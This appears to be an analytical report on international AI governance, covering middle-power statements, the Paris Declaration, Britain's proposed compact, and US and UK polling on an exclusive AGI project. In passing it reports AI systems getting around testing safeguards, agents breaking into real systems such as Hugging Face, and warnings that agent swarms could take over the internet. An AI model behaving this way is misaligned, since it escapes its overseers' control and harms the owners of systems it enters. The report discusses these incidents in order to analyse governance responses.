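No government outside the US and China is known to have endorsed an exclusive AGI project or a ban on companies training frontier models. Between September and November 2026, 24 of these governments signed at least one of two statements in favour of common standards, independent testing and incident reporting, all of which assume that companies will keep building frontier AI. The middle powers (states other than the US and China that have some influence in AI through their markets, chips, research or diplomacy) have the most obvious reason to want a joint project, because none of them has a company at the frontier. In June 2026 the US government showed how easily it could cut them off from American models. But countries that fear depending on others also have a reason to distrust a single developer.

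### Guterres and Sunak in 2023

UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported an AI agency modelled on the IAEA in 2023, and the MAGIC paper cited him that October. He described the danger about as strongly as the paper did. At the British summit in November, he compared AI to the Nazi threat that the codebreakers of Bletchley Park had fought, and said AI was "more insidious" but could be just as dangerous, according to Star Tribune's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*. He urged a coordinated global effort, which is a very vague remedy.

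The summit also gives a better idea of what British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak wanted than the report the paper cited about his plans to lobby President Biden. The Star Tribune reports that 28 countries, including the US and China, agreed to work towards "shared agreement and responsibility" about the risks. Several governments and leading companies also agreed to test models for safety before release, and Yoshua Bengio was to lead a report on the state of the science.

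Miotti had hoped the summit would limit the scaling of AI and commit governments to ending the race to AGI. It did neither, and binding rules were not among its goals. According to The Press and Journal's *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models*, Sunak said binding requirements would probably be necessary eventually, but governments first had to know exactly what they were legislating for. This is a good reason not to write detailed safety rules too early, but a weaker reason to reject a compute limit, which doesn't require anyone to know what a model can do.

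### The call launched by Finland and Norway

On 21 September 2026, Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched a statement at the UN on the most advanced models. The original text is the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It refers to AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and broken into real-world systems, and says that AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control. The signatories make three requests:

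- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release, and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should build on existing international arrangements and "explore creating" a new international institution.

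The institution would be able to do three things, and the statement describes each of them in only a few words.

| Power in the statement | What it could involve | What the statement does not provide |
|---|---|---|
| Set standards | Common tests or safety requirements for frontier models | A duty to obey them |
| Enable verification | Methods, training or inspectors for checking what developers do | A right to enter data centres |
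| Convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold | An emergency meeting of governments | Power to stop the developer |

Some reports overstate the institution's powers. The Swiss report *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* (cash.ch) says the institution would set binding standards and carry out checks, but the original statement says neither. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) correctly notes that the statement does not create an agency, specify the thresholds or set up compulsory global testing, all of which governments would have to negotiate.

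Støre compared the institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The comparison fits if the proposal's phrase "enable verification" comes to mean inspections. The proposal would still differ from MAGIC, because the institution would build nothing and the signatories do not ask companies to stop building. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, they don't explicitly ask for a slowdown either.

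The power to convene states is the most interesting of the three, because governments could use the meeting to agree on a halt. But they would meet only after a developer had crossed the threshold, which MAGIC's ban was meant to stop anyone outside the consortium from reaching. An emergency meeting would help only if the threshold were low enough to leave governments time to negotiate.

Guterres welcomed the call and repeated its request for an institution, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). A few days earlier, he had named "runaway artificial intelligence" as one of three existential threats, alongside the climate crisis and inequality. On the day of the launch, a UN scientific panel also published a brief on the loss of human control, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models*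 (2026). The next day, in his farewell address to world leaders, Guterres called for the "responsible pacing" of AI, according to Aguirre. So he now supports slower development as well as an inspectorate, but he has not asked anyone to take development away from the companies.

### Who signed, and who did not

22 leaders from 20 countries signed the statement at its launch, according to the press release *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Finland's president and prime minister both signed, as did Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission. The other countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The statement stayed open for more signatures, and a day later *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave the total as 21 countries and the Commission.

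The US, China and India did not sign, and Britain and France were also missing at the launch. The signatories therefore have little direct authority over the companies that worry them most, though they have some indirect power because advanced chips depend partly on German and Dutch industry. Nothing in the statement suggests that Germany or the Netherlands would withhold equipment to get the institution they want.

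Kazakhstan signed the call two months after becoming a founding member of WAICO, China's AI organisation. Its government therefore sees no conflict between signing the call and belonging to WAICO, which is reasonable while neither restricts what its members build.

India's absence is harder to explain, because Prime Minister Narendra Modi had asked for something similar. At the G20 summit in November 2025, he proposed a global compact on AI with human oversight, transparency and "safety-by-design", according to Outlook India's *Modi Calls For Global AI Compact And Human-Centred Tech At G20*. He also said that technology should be global and open source, not based on "exclusive models". A secret laboratory with a legal monopoly would be hard to reconcile with that preference, though he was not talking about an international AGI project.

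In an Indian Express opinion article, *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI*, an Indian defence and technology adviser cites the UN's work on cyber security as a warning about slow progress. A group of government experts first met in 2004 and agreed on 11 norms of responsible behaviour in 2015. The norms are still voluntary, and attacks on critical infrastructure continue. The writer wants a few AI rules to be binding from the start, including independent testing above a compute threshold and advance notice of large training runs. He says none of his measures would halt research.

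AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights organisation in Berlin, thinks negotiating any worldwide agreement is a distraction. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, told cash.ch that the talks would take years while the companies carried on. He says governments are losing control of companies, not of a technology, and that prison sentences or fines in the billions under existing law would soon end the companies' reckless behaviour. He is probably right that courts can act sooner than a new UN body. But his plan depends on the US prosecuting companies even though its president wants them to win a race, and it would not affect developers in a country that chooses not to enforce its laws. The delay would be worse for MAGIC, which needs a laboratory as well as a treaty.

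### The Paris Declaration

Britain and France joined a different statement on 9 November. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists them with Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. Nine companies also signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI. Google, Meta and xAI are not on the list.

The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, a public collection of non-sensitive test results, and faster warnings about serious incidents. The companies also promise to have a way of shutting down models within their control, "including during training and internal use". Hausenloy and colleagues wanted this ability to interrupt training too, but they wanted someone other than the company to hold it. The declaration says that national authorities should oversee compliance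 with safety standards, so a government could pass a law requiring a company to shut down a model, but the declaration does not require such a law.

The signatories of the September call wanted to explore creating an international institution. In Paris, governments and companies were more cautious, agreeing to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" and what it might cover. They also said that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. That claim is about managing risk and doesn't strictly rule out a joint developer, but governments that believe it are unlikely to give one organisation control of all frontier AI.

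*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French AI safety group CeSIA said the agreement lacked effective enforcement. France's announcement gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The same report says Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, wanted more exchanges on assessing risks but stressed that states could oversee models in different ways. A project with a single set of rules for everyone would leave much less room for such differences.

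### Britain's compact

AI was not a priority for Andy Burnham when he was about to become Britain's prime minister, according to Manthorpe's *Andy Burnham’s AI Question*. He took office in July 2026, and by September he was promising in a speech to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and to seek a single set of global principles and standards, according to *Andy Burnhamas*, a Lithuanian report by Kauno diena. In the same speech he announced a partnership with the US to use AI to help protect British infrastructure.

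On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point. He wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" built on one principle, that humans must always keep control of AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
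- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of these would create a joint developer or stop companies from training frontier models. Independent checks come closest to any part of MAGIC, and Britain is well placed to help with them. Its AI Security Institute tests models from leading companies, and the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that the US equivalent has about an eighth of its budget.

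The institute's advice may support a stronger position. In a letter to Burnham, it said there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. If humans must always keep control, and nobody knows how to control much more capable systems, the obvious conclusion is that nobody should build them yet. Miotti draws that conclusion, but Burnham has not. He has some reason for caution, because the institute was highly uncertain whether AI would outpace people's ability to oversee it.

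Burnham's timetable is a bigger problem, because the summit that would agree the compact is in November 2027, about 14 months after Amodei warned that a swarm of AI agents might take over the internet within six to twelve months. Burnham admits that the world cannot wait for the summit, and the institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026. A G20 agreement would cover the US and China, the countries that matter most, but Trump has already rejected international regulation of AI. Burnham may get Trump's signature only by leaving the compact voluntary.

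### The British campaign for a ban

Some British politicians want much more done about AI risk than their government does. In a House of Lords debate on 8 January 2026, one peer argued that preventing extinction from AI should be the global priority rather than one of several, and warned that companies were racing to build superintelligence despite acknowledging the risks (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

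LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) contains the proposal closest to an outside ban. Its Labour author signed an open letter for an international prohibition on superintelligence "for the foreseeable future" and wants Britain to lead the negotiations. The author also proposes a British law that would make it illegal to pursue superintelligence, and says the AI Security Institute could become the regulator that enforces it.

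The author presents the law as a way for Labour to keep its manifesto promise of binding regulation for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. More than a year after the election, the government had not introduced a bill. The author's proposal goes further than this promise, since a government could regulate those companies strictly and still let them try to build superintelligence.

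A British ban could affect Google DeepMind's research in London, but it could not stop the company from doing the same work in California. The article's proposal therefore depends much more on the international agreement than on the domestic law. The treaty it describes would prohibit the work without creating an international laboratory. The author is a campaigner within the governing party, and the government has not adopted the proposal.

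### Europe's rules and its shared laboratory

The EU already has binding rules on frontier models, which may make its officials less interested in new institutions. In October 2026, around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, called for an international body to set standards for containing AI systems with advanced cyber skills and keep a register of serious incidents. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, had said a few days earlier that the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI.

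This seems at odds with the September call, which von der Leyen signed and which asked UN members to explore an international institution. Virkkunen may have meant only that Europe's own law needs no additions. Even then, a rogue agent trained in another country could attack European computers even if nobody had sold the model in Europe.

Canada seems more interested in a new body. The Russian report *400 учёных потребовали международного надзора за продвинутыми ИИ-моделями* (2026) says that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has been discussing an international board for technological stability, but gives no details of what the board could do.

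Europeans usually use "CERN for AI" to mean a shared facility that would help Europe compete, like the one the International Center for Future Generations wants. Such a facility would need money, chips and researchers, but not a treaty with its rivals or a law banning them. A European government can therefore support one while strongly opposing MAGIC.

### How the US cut off Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government used export controls to force Anthropic to disable its model Fable 5. The policy writer Anton Leicht (2026) says in *The Moonshot* that the administration was worried about cybersecurity at home and chose export controls because they were the strongest tool available at short notice. He says it did not seriously consider the effect on American allies, who lost access to the leading model.

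Manthorpe describes a "major panic" among people outside the US who think about AI policy. The episode was alarming partly because no ally had provoked it, so better relations with Washington might not have prevented it. The US has also controlled access less visibly. CNA reports that until 11 October, the administration was blocking American companies from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to models for safety testing. Without that access, Britain could not have independently checked those models before release, however skilled its inspectors were.

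Leicht normally recommends that middle powers make deals for access to American AI and gain influence by becoming useful to the companies that build it. He still thinks this is their best chance, but he now takes seriously a worse scenario, in which the best AI gives its owners a decisive military and economic advantage and the US cannot be trusted to share it. In that case, he argues, a country must either own a frontier system or live at the mercy of those who do.

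He thinks no middle power could build one alone, because its capital markets are too shallow and the US might pressure it through trade or military cooperation. A group of democracies might manage it. The EU, Canada and Australia would be the most likely founders. Britain, Japan and South Korea would be welcome, but he doubts they would reliably join, because they depend too heavily on the US for security.

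The greatest danger to the group would be defection. The US could offer one member, perhaps Britain, large investments in data centres and an exemption from export controls, leaving the others with less money and talent. Leicht suggests that members commit most of their resources in advance so that they can't easily withdraw them. He says readers can take his essay either as a plan or as proof that the plan would never work. The second reading seems more realistic for now, since the governments he names have agreed only to explore institutions and share test results.

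### Sovereignty as a reason for and against a joint project

Leicht's coalition would develop AI jointly, but it would not ban development by others, and its purpose would be to add a competitor to the race. MAGIC would make such a coalition illegal. A middle power worried about being cut off therefore has several quite different options.

| Option | Who could still cut the country off | Main difficulty |
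|---|---|---|
| A national model | Suppliers of chips | Too expensive for any middle power alone, in Leicht's view |
| An access agreement with the US | The US government | The US might not keep its promise |
| A joint project of middle powers | Suppliers of chips, or other members | The cost, American pressure and defections |
| Intelsat for AGI | The US, which could block the release of a new model | The US would have to share control |
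| MAGIC | A majority of members, depending on the voting rule | The US and China would both have to join |

The case for joining an exclusive project is that a small share of control is better than none. When the US cut off Fable 5, its allies had no vote or warning and could not appeal. In MacAskill's plan, the other founders could at least bargain with their kill switches and the data centres outside the US. Joining would also cost far less than building a rival. If the eight smaller founders paid in proportion to their equity, they would together cover 15% of the costs.

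The case against is that members would give up the right to build an alternative. A country that relies on an American company today can switch to a Chinese or European model, even if it is worse, or start a project of its own. Under an outside ban it could do none of this above the compute limit, so it would depend on the project permanently. It would also have very little say in ordinary decisions. If the eight smaller founders shared their equity equally, each would have:

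15 ÷ 8 ≈ 1.9%

Under MacAskill's plan, the US could also legally repeat something like the Fable episode by blocking the release of a new model. The other founders could refuse consent to an American proposal, but they could not make the US agree to a release. They might fare better under MAGIC, since China would balance the US, though that would depend on the voting rule.

A middle power's decision should therefore depend on what it expects to happen without a project. If it could realistically build comparable AI or buy it elsewhere, it would lose a lot by accepting the ban. If the US and China will control the best AI anyway, the right to compete with them is worth very little, and even a 1.9% share with a working kill switch would be an improvement.

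A prohibition treaty would avoid the problem of who controls the project, because a country does not need access to a system that nobody has built. The middle powers would also give up less than the US or China, which would lose a lead or a realistic hope of one. On sovereignty alone, the middle powers ought to be the treaty's most natural supporters. The economic promise of AI may help explain why their governments have not endorsed it. The leaders who signed the September call asked for stronger oversight "without widening the gap" between countries in access to AI's benefits, and those in Paris described AI as an unprecedented source of economic and scientific progress. They might support a ban limited to superintelligence if they were sure it would preserve those benefits, but so far none of them has proposed one.

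## What does the public say in polls?

No pollster appears to have asked whether one international body should build the most advanced AI while everyone else is banned by law from building it. Polls on separate parts of that idea are common, at least in the US. Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly and under binding rules. More of them want the US to develop it with a broad coalition of friendly countries than alone, but they are much more divided about giving up American control.

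### The closest questions

The closest question in a large survey comes from RAND, an American research organisation. In March and April 2025, RAND asked 2,000 US adults who they would "trust most to manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026, *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*). People could choose the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight, or none of the above.

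The most common answer was "none of the above". Among people who chose an arrangement, more than half picked either the multinational or the public-private partnership. Sargent and colleagues conclude that Americans are broadly open to arrangements that go beyond a single country. But a public-private partnership could be entirely American, so the combined figure doesn't show how many people want other governments involved. Sargent and colleagues also treat "none of the above" as no opinion, though some people may have meant that they trusted nobody on the list.

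The question comes close to describing MAGIC's joint developer because it is about who operates the systems rather than just who writes the rules. It doesn't measure support for the ban, because people could trust a multinational partnership most and still want companies to compete with it.

Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, asked Americans in 2025 how the US should develop AI. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports that 42% preferred working with a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries, 19% with a smaller group of the closest allies, and 14% alone. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to prefer the broad coalition (58% to 30%), but only 19% of Republicans wanted the US to work alone.

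This is better evidence for MacAskill's plan than for MAGIC, because few Americans are likely to have counted China as a friendly country. In the same survey, 79% said it was important for the US to have more advanced AI than other countries. Many people therefore seem to want partners who would help the US stay ahead. Gallup did not ask whether anyone should have to stop developing advanced AI.

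### Slowing or halting development

The AI Policy Institute, a think tank, commissioned some of the first polls on slowing AI. In August 2023, a YouGov survey of 1,001 Americans for the institute found that 72% of voters wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that a more detailed version of the institute's question produced a result of 72% to 15%.

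A month later the institute and YouGov asked 1,118 Americans about superintelligence itself. Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* reports that 63% of voters wanted regulation to actively prevent it. The poll also gave five versions of the argument that the US should reach superintelligence before China, and a majority rejected each one.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, surveyed 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Its paper *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% wanted developers either to wait for proof that superhuman AI is safe and that people can control it, or never to build it at all. Only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible.

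That 64% combines two groups who would disagree about MAGIC. People who want to wait for proof of safety could support a laboratory that looks for it, but people who never want superhuman AI could not. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* puts the second group at 30% of the American public. If that figure comes from the same survey, which the timing suggests, the group that might accept MAGIC is:

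64 − 30 = 34%

The institute does separate the two answers for "expert-level" AI, which is less capable than superhuman AI: 17% said it should never be developed, and 40% wanted development halted until it is proven controllable and safe.

In September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, several news organisations and universities polled Americans about the pace of AI. The research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). Reuters and Ipsos surveyed 1,277 adults online over the four days ending 20 September, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Quinnipiac University published a poll on 30 September, and El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Arabic news report, gives its figures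 on pace. The Associated Press and the research centre NORC followed in October with a poll described in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

| Poll of US adults | What people could choose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | An immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe | 64% in favour |
| Politico, from The Blaze | Pause to reduce the risks, or continue | Pause 48%, continue 31%, don't know 22% |
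| Quinnipiac, from El Balad | Pause, slow down, keep the same pace, or speed up | Pause 30%, slow down 47%, same pace 14%, speed up 5% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, from The Straits Times | Slowing down is good, or bad | Good 55%, bad 13%, the rest unsure or no answer |
| AP-NORC, from the Los Angeles Times | AI is developing too fast, about right, or too slowly | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slowly 8% |

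Support for a pause is 64% in the first poll, 48% in the second and 30% in the third. The dates and samples differ, so wording may not explain the whole drop, but only Quinnipiac offered slowing down as a separate answer. Its first two groups together make up the 77% who want AI to develop more slowly than it does now. Most of them prefer something like the pacing that Amodei and Altman propose to the halt that MAGIC required. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* similarly says the network's September poll shows that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

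Answers to one question from that month are easier to reconcile with support for an international project. Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, told 1,000 registered US voters that superintelligent AI meant AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including research, strategy and persuasion. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building it. Some of them could want governments to build it instead, but 61% of respondents thought humans would keep little or no control over it, which is a reason to oppose any developer.

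### Two figures without a source

In a column for Townhall, a conservative American website, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute cites two polls without naming the pollsters. He writes that one, from September, found a majority, including Trump voters, in favour of an immediate halt to superintelligence development, and that 63% of people in the other believe the technology could destroy humanity.

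The 63% matches the Politico poll. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* explains that it counts everyone who saw at least a "moderate risk" of AI wiping out humanity. According to The Blaze, 17% thought this almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one:

17 + 20 + 26 = 63%

The moderate group is the largest of the three, and without it the total would be 37%. 72news.ru's Russian report on the same poll, *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом*, says another 15% saw a very small risk. Those people also think AI "could" destroy humanity, so the column's wording would fit 78% of the answers just as well. The figure measures how many people worry about extinction and doesn't show what they want governments to do about it.

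The poll behind the claim that most Trump voters want an immediate halt has not been identified, and until it is, the claim is not good evidence that they do. It was not the Politico poll, in which 48% of all adults and 44% of Trump voters wanted a pause. Bryson Gillette found a 58% majority, but it was for opposing companies building superintelligence. Quinnipiac found only 30% support for a pause.

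### An international treaty or agency

In 2023, ControlAI commissioned YouGov to poll the British electorate. According to *Taking control*, 78% supported a "global watchdog" to regulate powerful AI, and 74% thought the government should prevent AI from reaching superhuman capabilities. Since a watchdog is an inspectorate, the first figure shows support for something like an IAEA for AI.

American support for international action is lower when the question is more specific. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 55% of likely US voters supported coordinating with allies on AI standards and 26% opposed it, based on the institute's online survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026.

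In spring 2026, Fathom, an American organisation that works on AI governance, asked people to choose between international coordination on AGI and the US keeping full control of its own path. They preferred coordination by 49% to 41%, according to Fathom's *AI Governance*. Support for coordination fell when the question said explicitly that the US would give up some control over its AI decisions. Republicans were the only group to prefer national control.

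The best international evidence is a survey experiment run in December 2025 in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, had the survey company Dynata question 14,239 adults, at least 2,000 in each country. Participants chose between pairs of imaginary regulations. Each regulation put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either government or companies, and applied either nationally or internationally. These features varied independently, so the researchers could estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

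Safety mattered most. A regulation that put it first was 12 percentage points more likely to be someone's choice than one that put innovation first. That gap was about four times as large as the one between international and national rules:

12 ÷ 4 = 3 percentage points

People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the UK preferred international rules to national ones. Americans showed no clear preference, and people in China preferred national rules. This is unfavourable for MAGIC, which needs the US and China more than any other countries. The result is only indirect evidence, because the regulations concerned AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, and none would have stopped anyone from training a model. Across the seven countries together, people rated even the less popular options above the midpoint of the scale, so those who prefer national rules may still accept international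 ones.

### Government control in place of company control

In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 62% of Americans preferred AI safety standards led by the government, while 24% preferred standards led by companies. Similarly, 65% preferred required government review of the most capable models, and 22% preferred voluntary review.

Gallup asked who should write the rules for AI and let people choose more than one answer. It found that 54% wanted the US government to write them, 53% wanted companies to agree on shared rules, and 16% would let each company write its own. Independent experts were the most popular choice for testing AI systems before release, at 72%, while 48% chose the government.

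Public trust in AI companies depends heavily on what pollsters ask. El Balad reports that 74% of people in the Quinnipiac poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. When Fathom asked whom Americans trusted to govern AI, independent experts again came first, at 71%, but 61% trusted technology companies, more than trusted federal agencies (51%) or elected officials (37%). People may distrust the executives and still think their companies understand the technology better than the government does.

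Almost all of these questions assume that companies will keep building AI. Fathom came closer to asking about public ownership when it had people choose between public AI infrastructure and private companies; 50% chose public infrastructure and 37% chose private companies. But public infrastructure could mean computers for universities, which would not have to replace private companies.

The Future of Life Institute asked who should determine the course of advanced AI. International scientific organisations came first, with national government agencies a very close second. This is encouraging for a project run by scientists from many countries, but MAGIC would be a project of governments, and respondents were asked who should direct AI, not who should build it.

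### Other countries and changes over time

Politico's September poll covered 12,407 adults in six countries. 72news.ru reports that 50.8% of people in Britain, 50.2% in Canada, 48.3% in France, 47.7% in the US and 45.1% in Germany see risks in uncontrolled AI development. These are probably the shares who wanted a pause, since the American figure matches the 48% who did. 72news.ru also says that Spain was the least worried, with 39.8% in favour of continuing. If this reading is right, opinion on a pause is similar in Western countries whether or not they have a leading AI company.

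ControlAI and YouGov polled the British public again in 2025. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) reports that 73% favoured "halting the quick development of superintelligence". People who only wanted superintelligence to arrive more slowly could agree with that, so the result is weaker evidence of support for a ban than it seems. In the same poll, 71% supported a licensing regime, which would let licensed companies continue.

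Few pollsters have repeated exactly the same question for long, but the AIMS survey of attitudes to AI has. According to *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), 57.7% of Americans supported banning sentient AI in 2021, and the share had risen significantly by 2023. The question was about AI with feelings, though, and an AI could be very capable without having any.

Reuters and Ipsos have asked about AI's effect on society since March 2026. The share of respondents who called it negative rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest so far. A three-point change could easily be due to chance in a poll of this size.

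Comparing polls that asked different questions can suggest trends that aren't there. The AIMS results imply that about 49% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast around 2023, and AP-NORC's figure for October 2026 is 64%. But 19% of people in the AIMS survey were uncertain, whereas nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll chose one of its three answers. Opinion has probably moved towards caution after a year of accidents, but these two polls can't show by how much.

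### One ban, two results

The AI Policy Institute's June survey shows how much support for a policy can depend on the alternative offered. The institute asked the same 1,007 people both questions below, and each included a ban on AI more powerful than today's as an option.

| The alternative to a ban | Chose the ban | Chose the alternative | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation, with users responsible for anything illegal | 63% | 17% | 20% |
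| Mandatory standards to prevent bioweapons and loss of human control | 21% | 66% | 13% |

An advocate of a ban could truthfully report the first result, and an opponent could truthfully report the second. Since the same people answered both questions, it is possible to work out how many changed their answer. At least 42% of all voters chose the ban in the first question but not in the second:

63 − 21 = 42%

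Two thirds of the ban's original supporters apparently wanted protection from dangerous AI and chose the ban when the only alternative was to do nothing. A question about MAGIC would have the same problem, because a majority might prefer an international monopoly to an unregulated race and still prefer regulated companies to both.

Support also depends on which trade-off a question names. People seem willing to accept slower progress. In the Gallup survey, 80% wanted to keep rules on safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and in the Reuters/Ipsos poll 73% put safe development ahead of staying in front of other countries. People seem less willing to give up national control. When Fathom asked about AGI without naming a trade-off, 83% supported slowing it until people understood the risks better, but only 49% chose international coordination when the alternative was full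 American control. An exclusive international project would require the US to give up that control.

Many Americans also want both safety and leadership. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, which uses the same 2,000 respondents as Sargent and colleagues, reports that 72% rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10. Sargent and colleagues found that people who worried more about Chinese leadership were more likely to trust the US government or private firms to run advanced AI. Some people who like international partnerships in general might therefore not support one when the question mentions China.

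Sponsors influence polls mainly through the questions they choose. ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute campaign for a prohibition, and their polls ask whether people want one. Polls by Gallup, Quinnipiac and AP-NORC lean the same way, so sponsorship cannot explain the general wish for slower development and stronger rules, though it is a reason to doubt an exact percentage from a single question.

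How pollsters recruit people also matters. The AI Policy Institute used online panels that anyone could choose to join and weighted the answers to match the population. Pew Research Center (2025) recruits its American panel by randomly sampling home addresses, so nearly every adult has a chance of being selected. In March 2025, it asked 3,605 panel members about their trust in different countries and institutions to regulate AI, but trusting a body to regulate AI doesn't imply wanting it to build AI.

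Most people also know little about proposals like MAGIC, so many would have to form an opinion while answering a poll. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation tried to address this when it surveyed 3,610 registered voters on several AI proposals, including an international agency to regulate large AI projects. Before answering, participants read detailed briefings and arguments for and against each proposal, which experts on both sides had reviewed. A poll about an exclusive project would need to include at least as much explanation.

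### Why the answers do not add up to support for MAGIC

In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 63% preferred a ban to no regulation, 62% preferred government-led standards to company-led ones, and 55% supported coordinating with allies. Together, these positions somewhat resemble MAGIC, but answers to separate questions may not amount to support for it.

But they might be different majorities. The shares who did not give each of these answers are 37%, 38% and 45%, and if those groups did not overlap much, they could include everyone:

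37 + 38 + 45 = 120%

It is therefore possible, though unlikely, that not one person in the survey gave all three answers. At most 55% did.

Even someone who gave all three answers would not have endorsed an exclusive project. Government-led standards presuppose that there are companies to follow them. Countries can coordinate with allies without sharing a laboratory with them, let alone with China. The ban in the survey would last until research proved more powerful systems safe, with no exemption for an international body to build them in the meantime.

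*Taking control* cites polls on other questions as evidence of public support for MAGIC. Its appendix says that its proposals, which include MAGIC, "have considerable support from the US and UK public", and cites the 2023 polls by the AI Policy Institute and ControlAI. The results it lists concern slowing AI down, distrust of company executives, a watchdog and a limit on superhuman AI, but not a joint laboratory. It also says that 82% of Americans preferred to slow AI down, while Vox gives 72% for the institute's August poll. The higher figure may come from another question.

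A fair poll would describe the laboratory and the ban together, and tell respondents that China would be a partner and that American companies would have to stop developing AGI. It would also offer two alternatives, letting companies continue under regulation and a ban with no laboratory.
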